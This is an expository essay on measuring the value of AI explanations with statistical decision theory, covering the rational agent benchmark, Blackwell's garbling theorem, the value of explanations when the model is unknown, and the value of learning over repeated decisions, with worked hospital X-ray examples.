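# What single-decision benchmarks miss about the value of AI explanations

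## How a rational benchmark scores an AI explanation

Explainable AI is the part of machine learning research that tries to show people why a model gave a particular output. Researchers call any information that serves this purpose an "explanation", such as a weight for each input feature, a few similar past cases, or a counterfactual (a changed input that would have produced a different output). Practitioners already use explanations to check hypotheses and meet legal requirements, but Hullman, Guo and Ustun (2025) observe in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that the field still lacks reliable ways to tell whether an explanation is useful. They propose using statistical decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, to value an explanation by how much it improves someone's decision.

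Suppose a doctor has a patient's chest X-ray and must decide whether to order a biopsy. A model has scored the image for risk of disease, and the software lays a heat map over it, coloring the regions that raised the score. A doctor who reasons perfectly and knows how such images and scores relate to disease would gain nothing from the heat map, because the doctor already has the image and the score.

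### The decision problem and the benchmark

The calculation starts from a decision problem, which consists of a set of actions (biopsy or no biopsy), a set of possible states of the world (disease or no disease) and a utility that assigns a number to each pairing of action and state. The signal, $V$, is whatever the doctor sees before acting. Here it has up to three parts: the features $X$ (the image), the prediction $\hat{Y}$ (the risk score) and the explanation $Z$ (the heat map). The calculation also uses an information model, the joint probability distribution $p(v,s)$ of signals and states. This distribution specifies how often each combination of image, score and heat map goes with disease.

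The ideal agent knows the information model in full. On seeing a signal $v$, this agent uses Bayes' rule to work out the probability of each state, $p(s \mid v)$, and then takes the action with the highest expected utility. Averaging over all the signals that might turn up gives the rational agent benchmark:

$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,s) \mid V=v\big]\Big]$$

An agent who sees no signal can only take the single action that does best on average across all patients. That sets the baseline:

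$$R_\varnothing = \max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,s)\big]$$

The difference, $\Delta = R_V - R_\varnothing$, is the signal's value of information. It is never negative, because an ideal agent can ignore a useless signal. Nobody with only the same signals can score higher than $R_V$ on average.

The benchmark came out of research on charts. In *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023) wanted to separate how well people read a chart from how much the chart could have helped them. Their example is deciding whether to salt a parking lot before a cold night. Salting when it does not freeze loses 10 points, failing to salt when it does freeze loses 100, and the other two outcomes lose nothing. The expected low is always 5°C, but the uncertainty around it takes one of four equally likely values, which put the chance of freezing at about 0.6, 4.8, 10.6 or 15.9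 percent. Someone who never looks at the forecast does best by never salting, and loses 7.96 points on average. An ideal reader of a chart that shows the uncertainty salts on the two riskier kinds of night and loses 5.69 on average, so the chart is worth 2.27 points. A chart that shows only the expected temperature is worth zero because it looks the same every night.

Researchers can also use numbers like these to spot a weak experiment before running it. Wu and colleagues imagined paying participants one dollar per trial plus or minus a cent per point, and calculated that a perfect reader of the chart would earn only 2.5 percent more than a participant who never looked at it. With so little to gain from reading the chart, participants' poor scores would be hard to blame on the chart itself. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), by members of the same group, applies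 the method to AI advice. One of its benchmarks is an ideal agent who must accept the AI's recommendation exactly as often as the human participants did. Comparing people with this agent separates the error of accepting advice too often or too rarely from the error of accepting it in the wrong cases.

### Why the ideal agent gains nothing

The proof for explanations rests on the idea of a garbling. One signal is a garbling of another if somebody could produce it from the other without learning anything further about the state. Blurring an X-ray is a garbling, and so is reducing it to the word "abnormal" by a fixed rule. In the notation of *Multi-agent decision making* (2026), a signal $d'$ garbles a signal $d$ when

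$$\sigma'(d' \mid s) = \sum_{d} \kappa(d,d')\,\sigma(d \mid s), \qquad \sum_{d'} \kappa(d,d') = 1$$

Here $\sigma(d \mid s)$ is the probability of seeing $d$ when the state is $s$. For each original signal, $\kappa$ gives a probability distribution over the new signals that does not depend on $s$.

The mathematician David Blackwell (1919–2010) connected this idea to decisions in a theorem that Paxton (2026), in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, dates to 1951. As the lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) present it, one signal is a garbling of a second exactly when the second is more informative, meaning that every Bayesian agent does at least as well with the second in every decision problem. One direction is easy to show. Anyone who holds the original signal can run the lottery themselves and imitate someone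 who holds the garbled one, so the original can't be worse. The other direction, which is harder to prove, is that if one signal is not a garbling of a second, some agent would strictly prefer the first in at least one decision problem.

Hullman and colleagues apply the theorem twice in their Proposition 1. They assume that the software computes the explanation from the features and the prediction, so that $Z = \mathcal{E}(\hat{Y}, X)$ for some fixed function $\mathcal{E}$.

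First, anyone who holds the image and the score can work out the heat map. Given $x$ and $\hat{y}$, the heat map is $\mathcal{E}(\hat{y},x)$ with certainty, whether or not the patient is ill. In symbols,

$$p(x,\hat{y},z \mid s) = \mathbf{1}\big[z=\mathcal{E}(\hat{y},x)\big]\; p(x,\hat{y} \mid s)$$

and $s$ appears only in the last factor. The full set of three signals is therefore a garbling of the first two, and can be worth no more than they are. Second, anyone who holds all three can throw the heat map away, which makes the pair a garbling of the three. The pair can be worth no more either. Both inequalities hold only if

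$$R_{X \cup \hat{Y} \cup Z} = R_{X \cup \hat{Y}}$$

so the information gain of the explanation is zero.

The same reasoning applies to the risk score. The model computes it from the image, so an ideal agent who has the image gains nothing from the score. The benchmark therefore treats explanations and predictions the same way. Randomness in the explanation method doesn't change this result. LIME, a popular technique that scores features by observing how the model responds to altered copies of the input, picks those copies partly at random. But a random draw unrelated to the patient's disease gives the agent no information about it.

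An example with invented numbers shows how the zero arises. Suppose scans come in four equally common types. A biopsy has utility 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is not, while holding off has utility 0.4 either way, so a biopsy is the better choice when the chance of disease is above 0.4.

| Scan shows | Chance of disease | Risk score | Heat map marks | Best choice | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
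| Nothing unusual | 0.1 | Low | Nothing | Hold off | 0.4 |
| Lung shadow | 0.3 | High | Lung | Hold off | 0.4 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.6 | High | Heart | Biopsy | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.8 | High | Both | Biopsy | 0.8 |

Across all patients the chance of disease is 0.45, so an agent without signals orders a biopsy for everyone and $R_\varnothing = 0.45$. An agent who sees the scan makes the best choice in each row. The average of the last column is $R_X = 0.55$, so the scan is worth 0.10. Adding the risk score changes no choice, because each row has only one score. Each row also has only one heat map, so adding it leaves the benchmark at 0.55 and the heat map contributes $0.55 - 0.55 = 0$.

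Suppose the doctor sees the score but not the scan. "High" covers three rows, in which the chance of disease averages about 0.57. The ideal agent orders a biopsy for all of those patients and ends up with 0.525. A heat map would let the agent identify the patients with only a lung shadow and not biopsy them, which brings the figure back up to 0.55. The heat map is therefore worth 0.025 to a doctor without the scan and nothing to a doctor with it. It is worth nothing to the second doctor because the ideal agent already has all the information that went into the explanation. If the model used laboratory results that the doctor never saw, the heat map might well add information.

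### What people could still gain

Hullman and colleagues argue that if a heat map improves a real doctor's decisions, then that doctor was not making ideal use of the image. They do not conclude that explanations are useless, but an evaluator who expects one to help should be able to say how its users fall short of that ideal.

A misinformed agent works from a blurred version of the features. In the example, this could be a doctor who notices that something is off but cannot tell a lung shadow from an enlarged heart. The two middle rows then merge into one group with a 0.45 chance of disease, the doctor orders biopsies for the whole group, and average utility falls to 0.525. The risk score does not help because it is high for both conditions. A heat map that marks the lung or the heart lets the doctor distinguish them and restores average utility to 0.55. For this doctor, the heat map recovers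 a quarter of the scan's total value, although its information gain for the ideal agent is zero.

A misoptimizing agent knows the right probabilities but still chooses badly, perhaps from haste. The paper models this agent with a rule that makes better actions more likely than worse ones, but not certain. A doctor in the example who takes the worse action one time in five averages 0.50, losing half the value of the scan. The heat map could help this doctor check the score. If it marks the regions that the doctor would have looked at anyway, the doctor can rely on the score more, and otherwise less. This check depends on how well the doctor knows which regions matter. Someone who didn't know how features or scores relate to disease could not use it, and would need an explanation that gave information about the state directly, such as the probability that the score is right.

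Other research on AI assistance also distinguishes between how useful a signal could be and how well people use it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines a signal's value as how much it could reduce expected loss if used optimally, and notes that people may misread AI recommendations or give them too much or too little weight. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) go further and divide the behavioral loss, the gap between people and the benchmark, by its source. People may start from the wrong prior beliefs, fail to extract the information from the display, update their beliefs wrongly, or pick the wrong action given what they believe. A heat map is mostly meant to help with the second problem, so it would do little for a doctor who is badly wrong about how common the disease is.

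### Three values for one explanation

This produces three quantities, which the 2026 conference version of *Explanations are a Means to an End* presents as successive questions. Do the signals in the task contain anything worth extracting? Do people leave some of it unused in their own judgments? Do people decide better once they see the explanation?

The theoretic value of explanation answers the first of these:

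$$\Delta_{\mathcal{E}} = R_X - R_\varnothing$$

The name can be confusing at first, because this is the value of all the information in the features, and the heat map itself still adds nothing for the ideal agent. It is an upper bound because an explanation computed from the features can at best help a person extract the information already in them. In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman calls this bound "a property of the task, not the specific method", so swapping one kind of heat map for another doesn't change it. If the bound is tiny, the evaluator can skip the user study or find a better task.

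The potential human-complementary value narrows the question to what people have not already used. Write $\hat{Y}^H$ for the judgment that people reach unaided. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{compl}} = R_{\hat{Y}^H \cup X} - R_{\hat{Y}^H}$$

is the gain to an ideal agent who holds the human judgments and then receives the features too. The 2025 version of the paper has an example about house prices. Knowing a home's year of construction, number of bedrooms and building material improves the ideal agent's pricing by 24.2 percent, measured as average error relative to the sale price. Once the agent also has human price estimates to go on, the same features add only 9 percent. Most of what the features could teach was already in the estimates, and an explanation has correspondingly less to offer.

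Researchers can also design explanations around this quantity. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) adapted SHAP, a standard method that divides a prediction among the input features. Their version highlights how each feature affects the value of the AI's information beyond what human decisions already contain. In their online experiment, people who saw it alongside ordinary SHAP improved more over unaided decisions than people who saw ordinary SHAP alone or no explanation. Proposition 1 also gives the adapted explanation a value of zero, because an ideal agent with the features and the information model could have computed it on its own, which the participants evidently could not do.

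The behavioral value is what such experiments measure. It is the average performance of real people who have the explanation minus that of people who have everything except the explanation:

$$\Delta_{\text{behavioral}} = B - B_{\neg\mathcal{E}}$$

Unlike the first two quantities, it can be negative, which happens when the explanation leads people to make worse decisions. It can also exceed the theoretic value if people without the explanation do worse than the baseline, which is what they would score by ignoring every signal and always taking the best fixed action. The explanation can then improve their score by more than the features alone account for, because part of the gain comes from bringing them up to the baseline.

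Comparing participants' behavior with the benchmark only makes sense if they could have worked out the best action from what the experimenters told them. In their 2024 paper on experiments, Hullman and colleagues examined 39 studies that drew conclusions about flaws in people's AI-assisted decisions, and found that only 10 gave participants enough information to identify the best response in at least one condition. A study that doesn't give participants this information can still show that an explanation changed their performance, but not that those who did worse were reasoning badly.

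### The chest X-ray illustration

Hullman and colleagues applied their method to a real set of chest X-rays, with cardiac dysfunction as the disease. The image collection does not record the true diagnosis, so they inferred it from patients' blood tests for two markers of heart trouble, using age cutoffs from medical guidelines. They derived the human decisions from radiologists' written reports by running a rule-based classifier on eight findings likely to accompany heart problems, such as fluid in the lungs. They fine-tuned an existing X-ray model to produce the predictions, and generated two kinds of explanation: heat maps, made with LIME and SHAP, and similar cases. The utility had the same form as in the table above: 1 for a biopsy that finds disease, 0 for one that does not, and a fixed amount in between for holding off.

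The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly 25 percent of the baseline, which puts the baseline near 0.48 and the benchmark near 0.60. By the paper's own test, explanations have room to help in this task, since an ideal user of the images does noticeably better than someone who treats every patient alike. The LIME and SHAP explanations had little value without the image. This is consistent with the 0.12, which measures the value of the images. Finding out whether a heat map helps doctors gain any of that value would take an experiment with doctors.

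The figure is also an estimate that depends on how the X-rays are grouped. No two X-rays are identical, so an agent who learned from the raw data would memorize each image's diagnosis and appear perfect. The authors therefore group similar images into clusters and search for the grouping with the highest value for which performance on the two halves of the data differs by less than 0.01. Grouping discards detail, so they warn that people who see the original images might outperform the supposed upper bound. They recommend that user studies show participants the grouped signals.

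### Five assumptions behind the zero

Because Proposition 1 is a theorem, an explanation can have positive value only if at least one of the proposition's conditions fails. Five of these conditions matter for the uses people commonly claim for explanations, and each may cause the benchmark to miss a purpose that explanations serve.

1. The agent knows the information model. This may hide the use of explanations to find out how a model behaves and where it fails.
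2. There is one decision. This may hide learning that pays off in later cases.
3. Computation is unlimited. This may hide the work of making information usable for someone with a few minutes per patient.
4. There is one agent. This may hide what an explanation does for other people, such as a patient who disputes a decision or a body that oversees the hospital.
5. The utility is fixed. This may hide the part that reasons play in settling what a good decision is, and any claim that people have to be given reasons at all.

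The fifth assumption matters only where the explanation itself changes what someone values, or where the value lies in something other than the action and the state. Blackwell's theorem covers every decision problem, so the zero does not depend on the choice of payoffs. Doctors who weigh a missed disease differently in younger and older patients would all arrive at it. The theoretic value does depend on the payoffs. For evaluators who cannot agree on them, Hullman and colleagues offer a worst-case version, which takes the lowest value over a family of simple utilities that differ in how sure someone must be before acting.

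A separate body of theory addresses the third assumption. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) uses the example of an intercepted message in code. By the standard measure, the message already contains the enemy's plans, since an agent with infinite computing power could decrypt it. For everybody else, decrypting it creates usable information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) extends the point to learning systems. Its examples include AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman play from only the rules of the game, with no human data, although by the classical theory it had learned almost nothing. A heat map is a fixed transformation of an image, just as decryption is of a message. Neither paper tests explanations on people, so together they establish at most that the garbling argument fails for agents with limited computation.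 They don't show whether a given heat map makes the information in an image easier to use, as decryption does for a message, or only removes some of it, as blurring does.

Hullman and colleagues extend their framework beyond doctors' decisions about single patients to recourse, debugging and auditing. In recourse, a rejected loan applicant chooses new values for the features in a credit report, and the utility is higher the closer the lender's new prediction is to the one the applicant wants. In debugging, a developer chooses a revised model, and the utility is its accuracy on test data. In auditing, a researcher tries to identify the flaw in the data behind a model's bad behavior. Hullman and colleagues ran a simple version of the audit with two language models, one they had trained on toxic comments and one on harmless comments. The auditor had to flag the toxic model, with or without help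 from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can label. A third language model stood in for the human auditor, so the exercise shows how to set up the problem more than how well people would do.

Critics say the benchmark misses these purposes, but the paper that proposes it expresses them as actions, states and utilities. The paper also concedes that some decisions, such as a bet on a disruptive start-up, may be hard to express this way. But much of the dispute is about the single-decision form, with one choice, one agent and a known information model, at least as much as it is about decision theory itself. The audit already fits that form poorly, because the unknown state is the model, and an explanation drawn from the model's internals may depend on more than the prompt and the output.

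## What an explanation reveals to someone who does not know the model

Proposition 1 gives an explanation zero value because the ideal agent could have computed it. But nobody can compute LIME's heat map from an X-ray and its risk score alone. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the image, so the agent would also need to know how the model scores images that don't come from real patients. SHAP compares the model's output with its outputs on a set of background examples, and a sparse autoencoder uses the network's internal activity. An agent who is unsure which model produced the score can't reproduce these explanations, and may learn something about the model from them.

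Other researchers include the model in their notation. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) writes a feature-scoring method as $\Phi(f,\mu,x)$, where $f$ is the model, $\mu$ the background examples and $x$ the input. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of privacy attacks that exploit explanations, also defines an explanation as a function of the model, the input and any other resources the method uses. Hullman and colleagues write $\mathcal{E}(\hat{Y},X)$, with no $f$. They fix one model from the start, which makes $f$ part of the function $\mathcal{E}$, and their ideal agent knows how that model's outputs relate to disease. If the agent does not know $f$, it no longer follows that the explanation adds zero value. This is an argument from their definitions, not a published theorem.

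### When the explanation has value

Suppose the agent starts with a prior $\pi(f)$, a probability for each model that might be in use. Seeing the input $x$ and the prediction $\hat{y}$ rules out every model that would have predicted something else. The explanation $z$ then shifts the probabilities of those that remain:

$$\pi(f \mid x,\hat{y},z) \;\propto\; \pi(f)\;\mathbf{1}[f(x)=\hat{y}]\;p(z \mid x,f)$$

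For the explanation to be worth anything, there must be some input and prediction for which both of these hold:

1. The distribution $p(z \mid x,f)$ differs between models that are still possible.
2. No single action is best under all of those models.

If the explanation looks the same whichever model is in use, it is a garbling of what the agent already has, so it adds no information. If one action is best under every model the agent still considers possible, it is also best under any mixture of them, and the agent will take it whatever the explanation shows. Even when the explanation varies with the model and no single action is best under all of them, the explanation may still be too weak to change the decision. It has positive value exactly when there is some chance that, after the agent sees it, none of the actions that looked best beforehand is still best.

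There is also a ceiling. An explanation computed from the input and the model can't be worth more than learning outright which model is in use:

$$0 \;\le\; R_{X \cup \hat{Y} \cup Z} - R_{X \cup \hat{Y}} \;\le\; R_{X \cup \hat{Y} \cup F} - R_{X \cup \hat{Y}}$$

where $F$ is the identity of the model.

Which model scored an X-ray matters to doctors whose own reading of the image misses something, and to developers and auditors, whose task concerns the model itself. An ideal agent with the image would have no use for the score, and so no need to know which model produced it.

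### Two hospitals

An invented example shows how much this can be worth. A model predicts disease from chest X-rays. Its training data came from hospital A, which examined its sickest patients on a separate scanner that leaves a small mark in the corner of the image. The model may therefore rely on the lungs or on the mark. The doctor assigns a probability of 0.7 to the lungs and 0.3 to the mark.

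At hospital A both versions give identical predictions and are right 90 percent of the time. Knowing which one is in use would not change what the doctor does, so even an explanation that identified the version with certainty would be worth 0.

At hospital B the mark has nothing to do with disease. A model that relies on the lungs is still right 90 percent of the time, while one that relies on the mark is right 50 percent of the time. The doctor alone is right 75 percent of the time, and must choose between following the model and trusting that reading. A correct diagnosis has utility 1 and a wrong one 0. Without an explanation, following the model yields

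$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.78$$

which beats 0.75, so the doctor follows it. An explanation that always revealed the version would let the doctor follow the model when it relies on the lungs and ignore it otherwise:

$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.75 = 0.855$$

The ceiling on any explanation's value at hospital B is therefore 0.075 per decision.

Now suppose an imperfect explanation flags the mark with probability 0.8 if the model uses the mark and 0.1 if it does not.

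| Explanation | How often | Chance the model uses the mark | Accuracy if the doctor follows the model | Accuracy alone | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags the mark | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.75 | Own reading |
| Does not flag it | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 0.75 | Follow the model |

Average accuracy rises to 0.8295, a gain of 0.0495 per decision. Correct flags add 0.06 by steering the doctor away from a model that is no better than a coin toss, and false flags subtract 0.0105 by making the doctor distrust a good model.

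A weaker explanation could be worth nothing. The doctor should stop following the model only if the chance that it uses the mark exceeds 0.375. If the explanation flagged the mark 50 percent of the time when the model used it and 40 percent of the time when it didn't, a flag would raise that chance from 0.30 to about 0.35. The doctor would then follow the model with or without a flag, even though the explanation depends on the model and the model matters to the choice.

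A doctor can also learn from whether the model agrees with their own reading. This does not change these figures if the doctor and the model make mistakes independently, each is wrong equally often on sick and healthy patients, and the two groups of patients are the same size. The doctor only has to choose when they and the model disagree, and should still side with whichever the calculation above favors.

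### What can take the explanation's place

The gain disappears if the doctor already knows the joint distribution of images, predictions and disease at hospital B. Such a doctor knows whether the model is right 90 or 50 percent of the time there, acts accordingly, and averages 0.855 over the two possibilities with or without the explanation. Proposition 1 assumes an agent with this knowledge. Its result of zero value is correct for someone who knows how the model performs where it is used, but a doctor is unlikely to know this when the model is new.

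Labeled cases can supply the same knowledge. Suppose the doctor learns the true diagnosis of some patients at hospital B and compares it with the model's prediction. A model that uses the mark is five times as likely to make a mistake as one that doesn't, so even one labeled case would raise accuracy on later patients by 0.027 on average. Five would raise it by 0.052, slightly more than the imperfect explanation does. But the explanation is available before the first diagnosis comes back. A doctor who saw the flag once and acted on it for the next 200 patients would expect to make about ten fewer errors while waiting for their diagnoses. Once all 200 had arrived, the doctor could tell from them whether the model uses the mark, and the explanation would add almost nothing.

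The explanation is therefore worth more where labels are slow or expensive to obtain. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) similarly argues for studying models on familiar data to anticipate their behavior on unfamiliar data, where labels are often scarce. It also acknowledges that current methods still struggle to detect failures on unfamiliar data.

Another substitute is to test the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this for finding out whether a model depends on something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. Someone with access to the model could erase the mark from a few images and see whether the predictions change. If they do, a heat map that highlights the mark adds nothing to what the test has already shown.

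### How well real explanations tell models apart

The figures of 0.8 and 0.1 were invented, and a real method could do much better or much worse. At one extreme, an explanation can reveal the whole model. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) studied explanations that show the gradient, which is how much the output would change with a small change in each feature. For a linear model $f(x)=\langle w,x\rangle$, the gradient is the list of weights, $\nabla_x f(x)=w$, so one explanation identifies the model. For a network with one hidden layer of $h$ units, they proved that, under mild conditions, on the order of $h \log h$ queries are enough regardless of the number of input features, whereas the number needed with predictions alone also grows with the number of features. They considered this a problem for companies that want to keep their models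 secret. Oksuz and colleagues propose measuring the same leak by comparing one observer's success with and without the explanation while holding everything else fixed. The decision framework calculates information gain in the same way, apart from the choice of goal.

SHAP and a related method, Integrated Gradients, can fail badly at the same task. Both satisfy two rules meant to make them trustworthy. The feature scores must add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the background examples, and if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score must depend only on its own function. Bilodeau and colleagues asked whether a user of such a method could tell which of two hypotheses about a model is true, for example whether its output responds to small changes in a feature. They proved that for reasonably rich classes of models,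 including most neural networks, the user can't be sure of beating random guessing, because models with identical scores can behave completely differently near the input. In the hospital example, guessing corresponds to a flag that is equally likely under both versions and so has no value.

That proof concerns the worst case over all models, whereas the doctor averages over a prior, so a SHAP explanation could still be useful at hospital B. But the same paper also reports failures on average, both in theory and on eight standard datasets. A hospital would need evidence that its explanation method can distinguish the versions it is worried about.

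Explanations can also differ between models in ways that make no difference to the decision. According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), when two features carry nearly the same information, retraining the model with a different random seed can flip SHAP's ranking of them up to half the time. SHAP describes each model correctly. But if the retrained models make the same predictions for the same loan applicants, a lender gains nothing from knowing which ranking applies. The difference could start to matter if the two features stopped carrying the same information, as happens with the mark and the lungs at hospital B.

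How sensible an explanation looks is a poor guide to whether it identifies the model. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied sparse autoencoders to language models and to copies of them with random weights. The paper scored each feature by how well another language model could use a short description of the feature to pick out the text that activated it. In many settings, the scores were similar for trained and random models. But the features contained information about the model that this usual score missed. Features from random models tended to respond to one or a few specific words, and they did not become more complex in later layers.

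Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) report the closest real counterpart to the two hospitals in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of parentheses, using examples that fitted both of two rules. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many opening as closing parentheses. Under the nesting rule, the parentheses must also pair up in the right order. Every model reached at least 99 percent accuracy on familiar strings, just as both versions of the X-ray model do equally well at hospital A. On 1,000 new strings where the rules disagree, about a quarter of the models followed the counting rule every time, and about a tenth followed the nesting rule at least 90 percent of the time. Most of the rest fell in between.

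The researchers then looked inside the models while the models processed only familiar strings. In some models, an attention head (a component that controls which parts of the input the network draws on) tracked where a closing parenthesis had come too early. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 percent of those with such a head went on to apply the nesting rule to most of the new strings. However, 32 percent of the models that applied the rule this way had no such head, so checking for one would have missed them.

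What this information adds depends on what the observer already knows. When Li and colleagues tested their predictors on held-out models, those that used the attention heads ranked a nesting model above another model 85 percent of the time. Predictors that used only three of the training settings, such as the number of layers, did so 95 percent of the time. But when the held-out models came from a combination of settings that the predictors had not seen, accuracy fell to 54 percent using the settings, close to chance, and 73 percent using the heads. Looking inside the models was therefore most useful when the observer had not seen models with the same combination of settings.

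The heads could predict the behavior without causing it. When the researchers disabled attention patterns in models with one common type of these heads, the models followed the nesting rule more closely, which suggests that the heads had been interfering. An explanation can therefore be useful as evidence even if it is not a correct account of how the model works. The researchers caution that their tasks were artificial, and that it may not be possible to look for patterns across hundreds of models when the systems are larger.

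### The price of putting the model in the state

A defender of the benchmark can accept all of this and treat the unknown model as part of the state, along with the disease. The explanation is then an ordinary signal about that larger state, and Blackwell's theorem applies unchanged. The definition of information gain in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* requires only a loss function and the joint distribution of the outcome and the signal, and the outcome can include the identity of a model. The 0.0495 in the hospital example is information gain in this sense.

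The reply is right, but it requires somebody to supply a prior over models. In the hospital example, the answer depends heavily on this prior. The table varies only the initial probability that the model relies on the mark.

| Prior probability of the mark | Accuracy without explanation | Value of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.0065 |
| 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.0495 |
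| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.0425 |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 |

This explanation is no use to someone who starts out confident either way, because the flag is not reliable enough to change their mind. Two evaluators could therefore agree about the model's accuracy, the doctor's accuracy and the flag's reliability, and still disagree about whether the hospital should pay for the explanation. Both also assign no probability to any version of the model that neither has thought of.

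The doctor also has to know what each version would mean for patients. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) proved that an explanation derived only from the model can improve a person's understanding of the model. But once the person sees the prediction, the explanation can't improve their understanding of the truth, or of when the model is wrong, unless they know something about the task. Their example is an alien who knows no human language and has to sort articles by topic. A highlight on the word "basketball" would teach the alien that the model connects this string of symbols with sports, but not whether it should. Similarly, a flag on the scanner mark is useful only to a doctor who knows that the mark doesn't indicate disease at hospital B.

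Researchers can create a prior by building the models themselves. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues trained algorithms to stand in for user-study participants, to check which explanations contained enough information for the task. In one task, the algorithm had to tell whether a model's training data contained a systematic error, such as missing values filled in with the average. All explanations of one model have the same right answer, so the researchers had to generate many models, some from corrupted data and some from clean data. The share of corrupted models in such a test acts as the prior. A hospital that buys one model from a vendor has no comparable share to use as a prior.

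### Does Proposition 1 cover the audit?

The audit by Hullman and colleagues, in which the auditor must tell a toxic language model from a harmless one, already includes the model in the state. The signals are a prompt, the text that the model generated from it, and descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. The proof of Proposition 1 works only if the input and the prediction determine the explanation regardless of the state. That assumption is reasonable for chest X-rays, because a patient's disease doesn't alter the model that reads the image. In the audit, a different state means a different model. If the autoencoder reads the activity of the model under test, the toxic and harmless models could give the same polite reply to the same prompt while different features were active inside them. The explanation would then depend on the state even with the prompt and reply held fixed, so the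 proof would fail and the explanation could have value to an ideal agent. If instead the autoencoder described each prompt in the same way whichever model had received it, the explanation would be a function of the prompt, and its value to an ideal agent would still be zero.

The theoretic value of explanation, $R_X - R_\varnothing$, is meant to be an upper bound on what an explanation can contribute, but in the audit it may be too low. The experimenters assigned the two models to prompts at random, so a prompt on its own carries no information about which model received it. Taken literally, the bound is therefore zero, even though someone might be able to identify the toxic model from the reply or the active features.

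The paper's method of estimating the benchmark could hide this. It sorts cases by explanation and prediction before grouping similar inputs, so each input's group also reveals its explanation and prediction. This is harmless for X-rays, because the image determines both. In the audit, the method would count information from the model as information from the prompt. A better cap would be the value of learning which model is in use. If the experimenters used the two models equally often, that value is 0.5, the difference between a coin toss and a perfect score.

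Random assignment also determined the audit's prior. An outside auditor with a single model from a company would have to choose a prior before valuing the explanation.

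## Counting the value of learning over many decisions

A doctor might learn from one patient's X-ray that an enlarged heart is a stronger sign of disease than a lung shadow, and can then use that lesson on every later patient. A single-decision benchmark measures only the lesson's benefit to the first patient.

Explanations can teach people about the task, such as how often an enlarged heart goes with disease. They can also teach people when the AI is right, as the flag did for the doctor at hospital B. A heat map that marks the heart could teach either lesson. A doctor who trusts the model may learn that hearts matter, while a doctor who already knows this may learn that the model is using the right part of the image. What doctors learn about hearts stays useful when the hospital changes its software, but what they learn about the model may not.

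### The repeated decision problem

To count later benefits, the decision problem needs a sequence of cases and a description of what the decision-maker believes at each one. Let $b_t$ be the doctor's beliefs before patient $t$, including beliefs about how signals relate to disease. The doctor sees a signal $v_t$, takes the action $a_t$ that looks best given $b_t$ and $v_t$, and may then find out the true state $s_t$. The total value is

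$$U=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\delta^{t}\,u(a_t,s_t)\Big],\qquad b_{t+1}=B(b_t,v_t,s_t)$$

The discount factor $\delta$, between 0 and 1, sets how much each later patient counts compared with the one before. The function $B$ describes how the doctor learns. If nobody tells the doctor the outcome, $B$ does not depend on $s_t$.

An explanation shown with the first patient changes $b_1$, and through it every later decision. Writing $u_t^{z}$ for the utility at patient $t$ with the explanation and $u_t$ for the utility without it, the explanation is worth

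$$\mathbb{E}\big[u_0^{z}-u_0\big]\;+\;\sum_{t\ge 1}\delta^{t}\,\mathbb{E}\big[u_t^{z}-u_t\big]$$

The single-decision benchmark keeps the first term and drops the sum.

Repetition alone does not make an explanation valuable to the ideal agent. That agent knows the information model, so if patients arrive independently, past cases contain nothing that would help with the next one:

$$p(s_t \mid v_t,\text{all past cases}) = p(s_t \mid v_t)$$

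The agent never changes its beliefs about how signals relate to disease, and its total is the single-decision benchmark multiplied by $1/(1-\delta)$. The explanation's value is zero because every term in it is zero.

### Learning when to rely on the AI

*Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies a decision-maker who has to learn when to follow an AI. Before each yes-or-no decision, this person has some confidence that the answer is yes, and then sees the AI's confidence. The person has to learn which decision is best for each combination of the two. The paper measures how much is lost during this learning by the expected regret, which is the total utility the person loses on average, compared with someone who used the best rule from the start.

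An explanation that stated the best rule at the outset would prevent exactly this regret, so their results also show how the value of such an explanation grows with the number of decisions. With $|\mathcal{H}|$ levels of human confidence, $|\mathcal{B}|$ levels of AI confidence and $T$ decisions, they prove that the worst-case regret of any learning method is at least of order $\sqrt{|\mathcal{H}|\,|\mathcal{B}|\,T}$. At that rate, a hundred times as many decisions would make the explanation worth ten times as much in total, but a tenth as much per decision.

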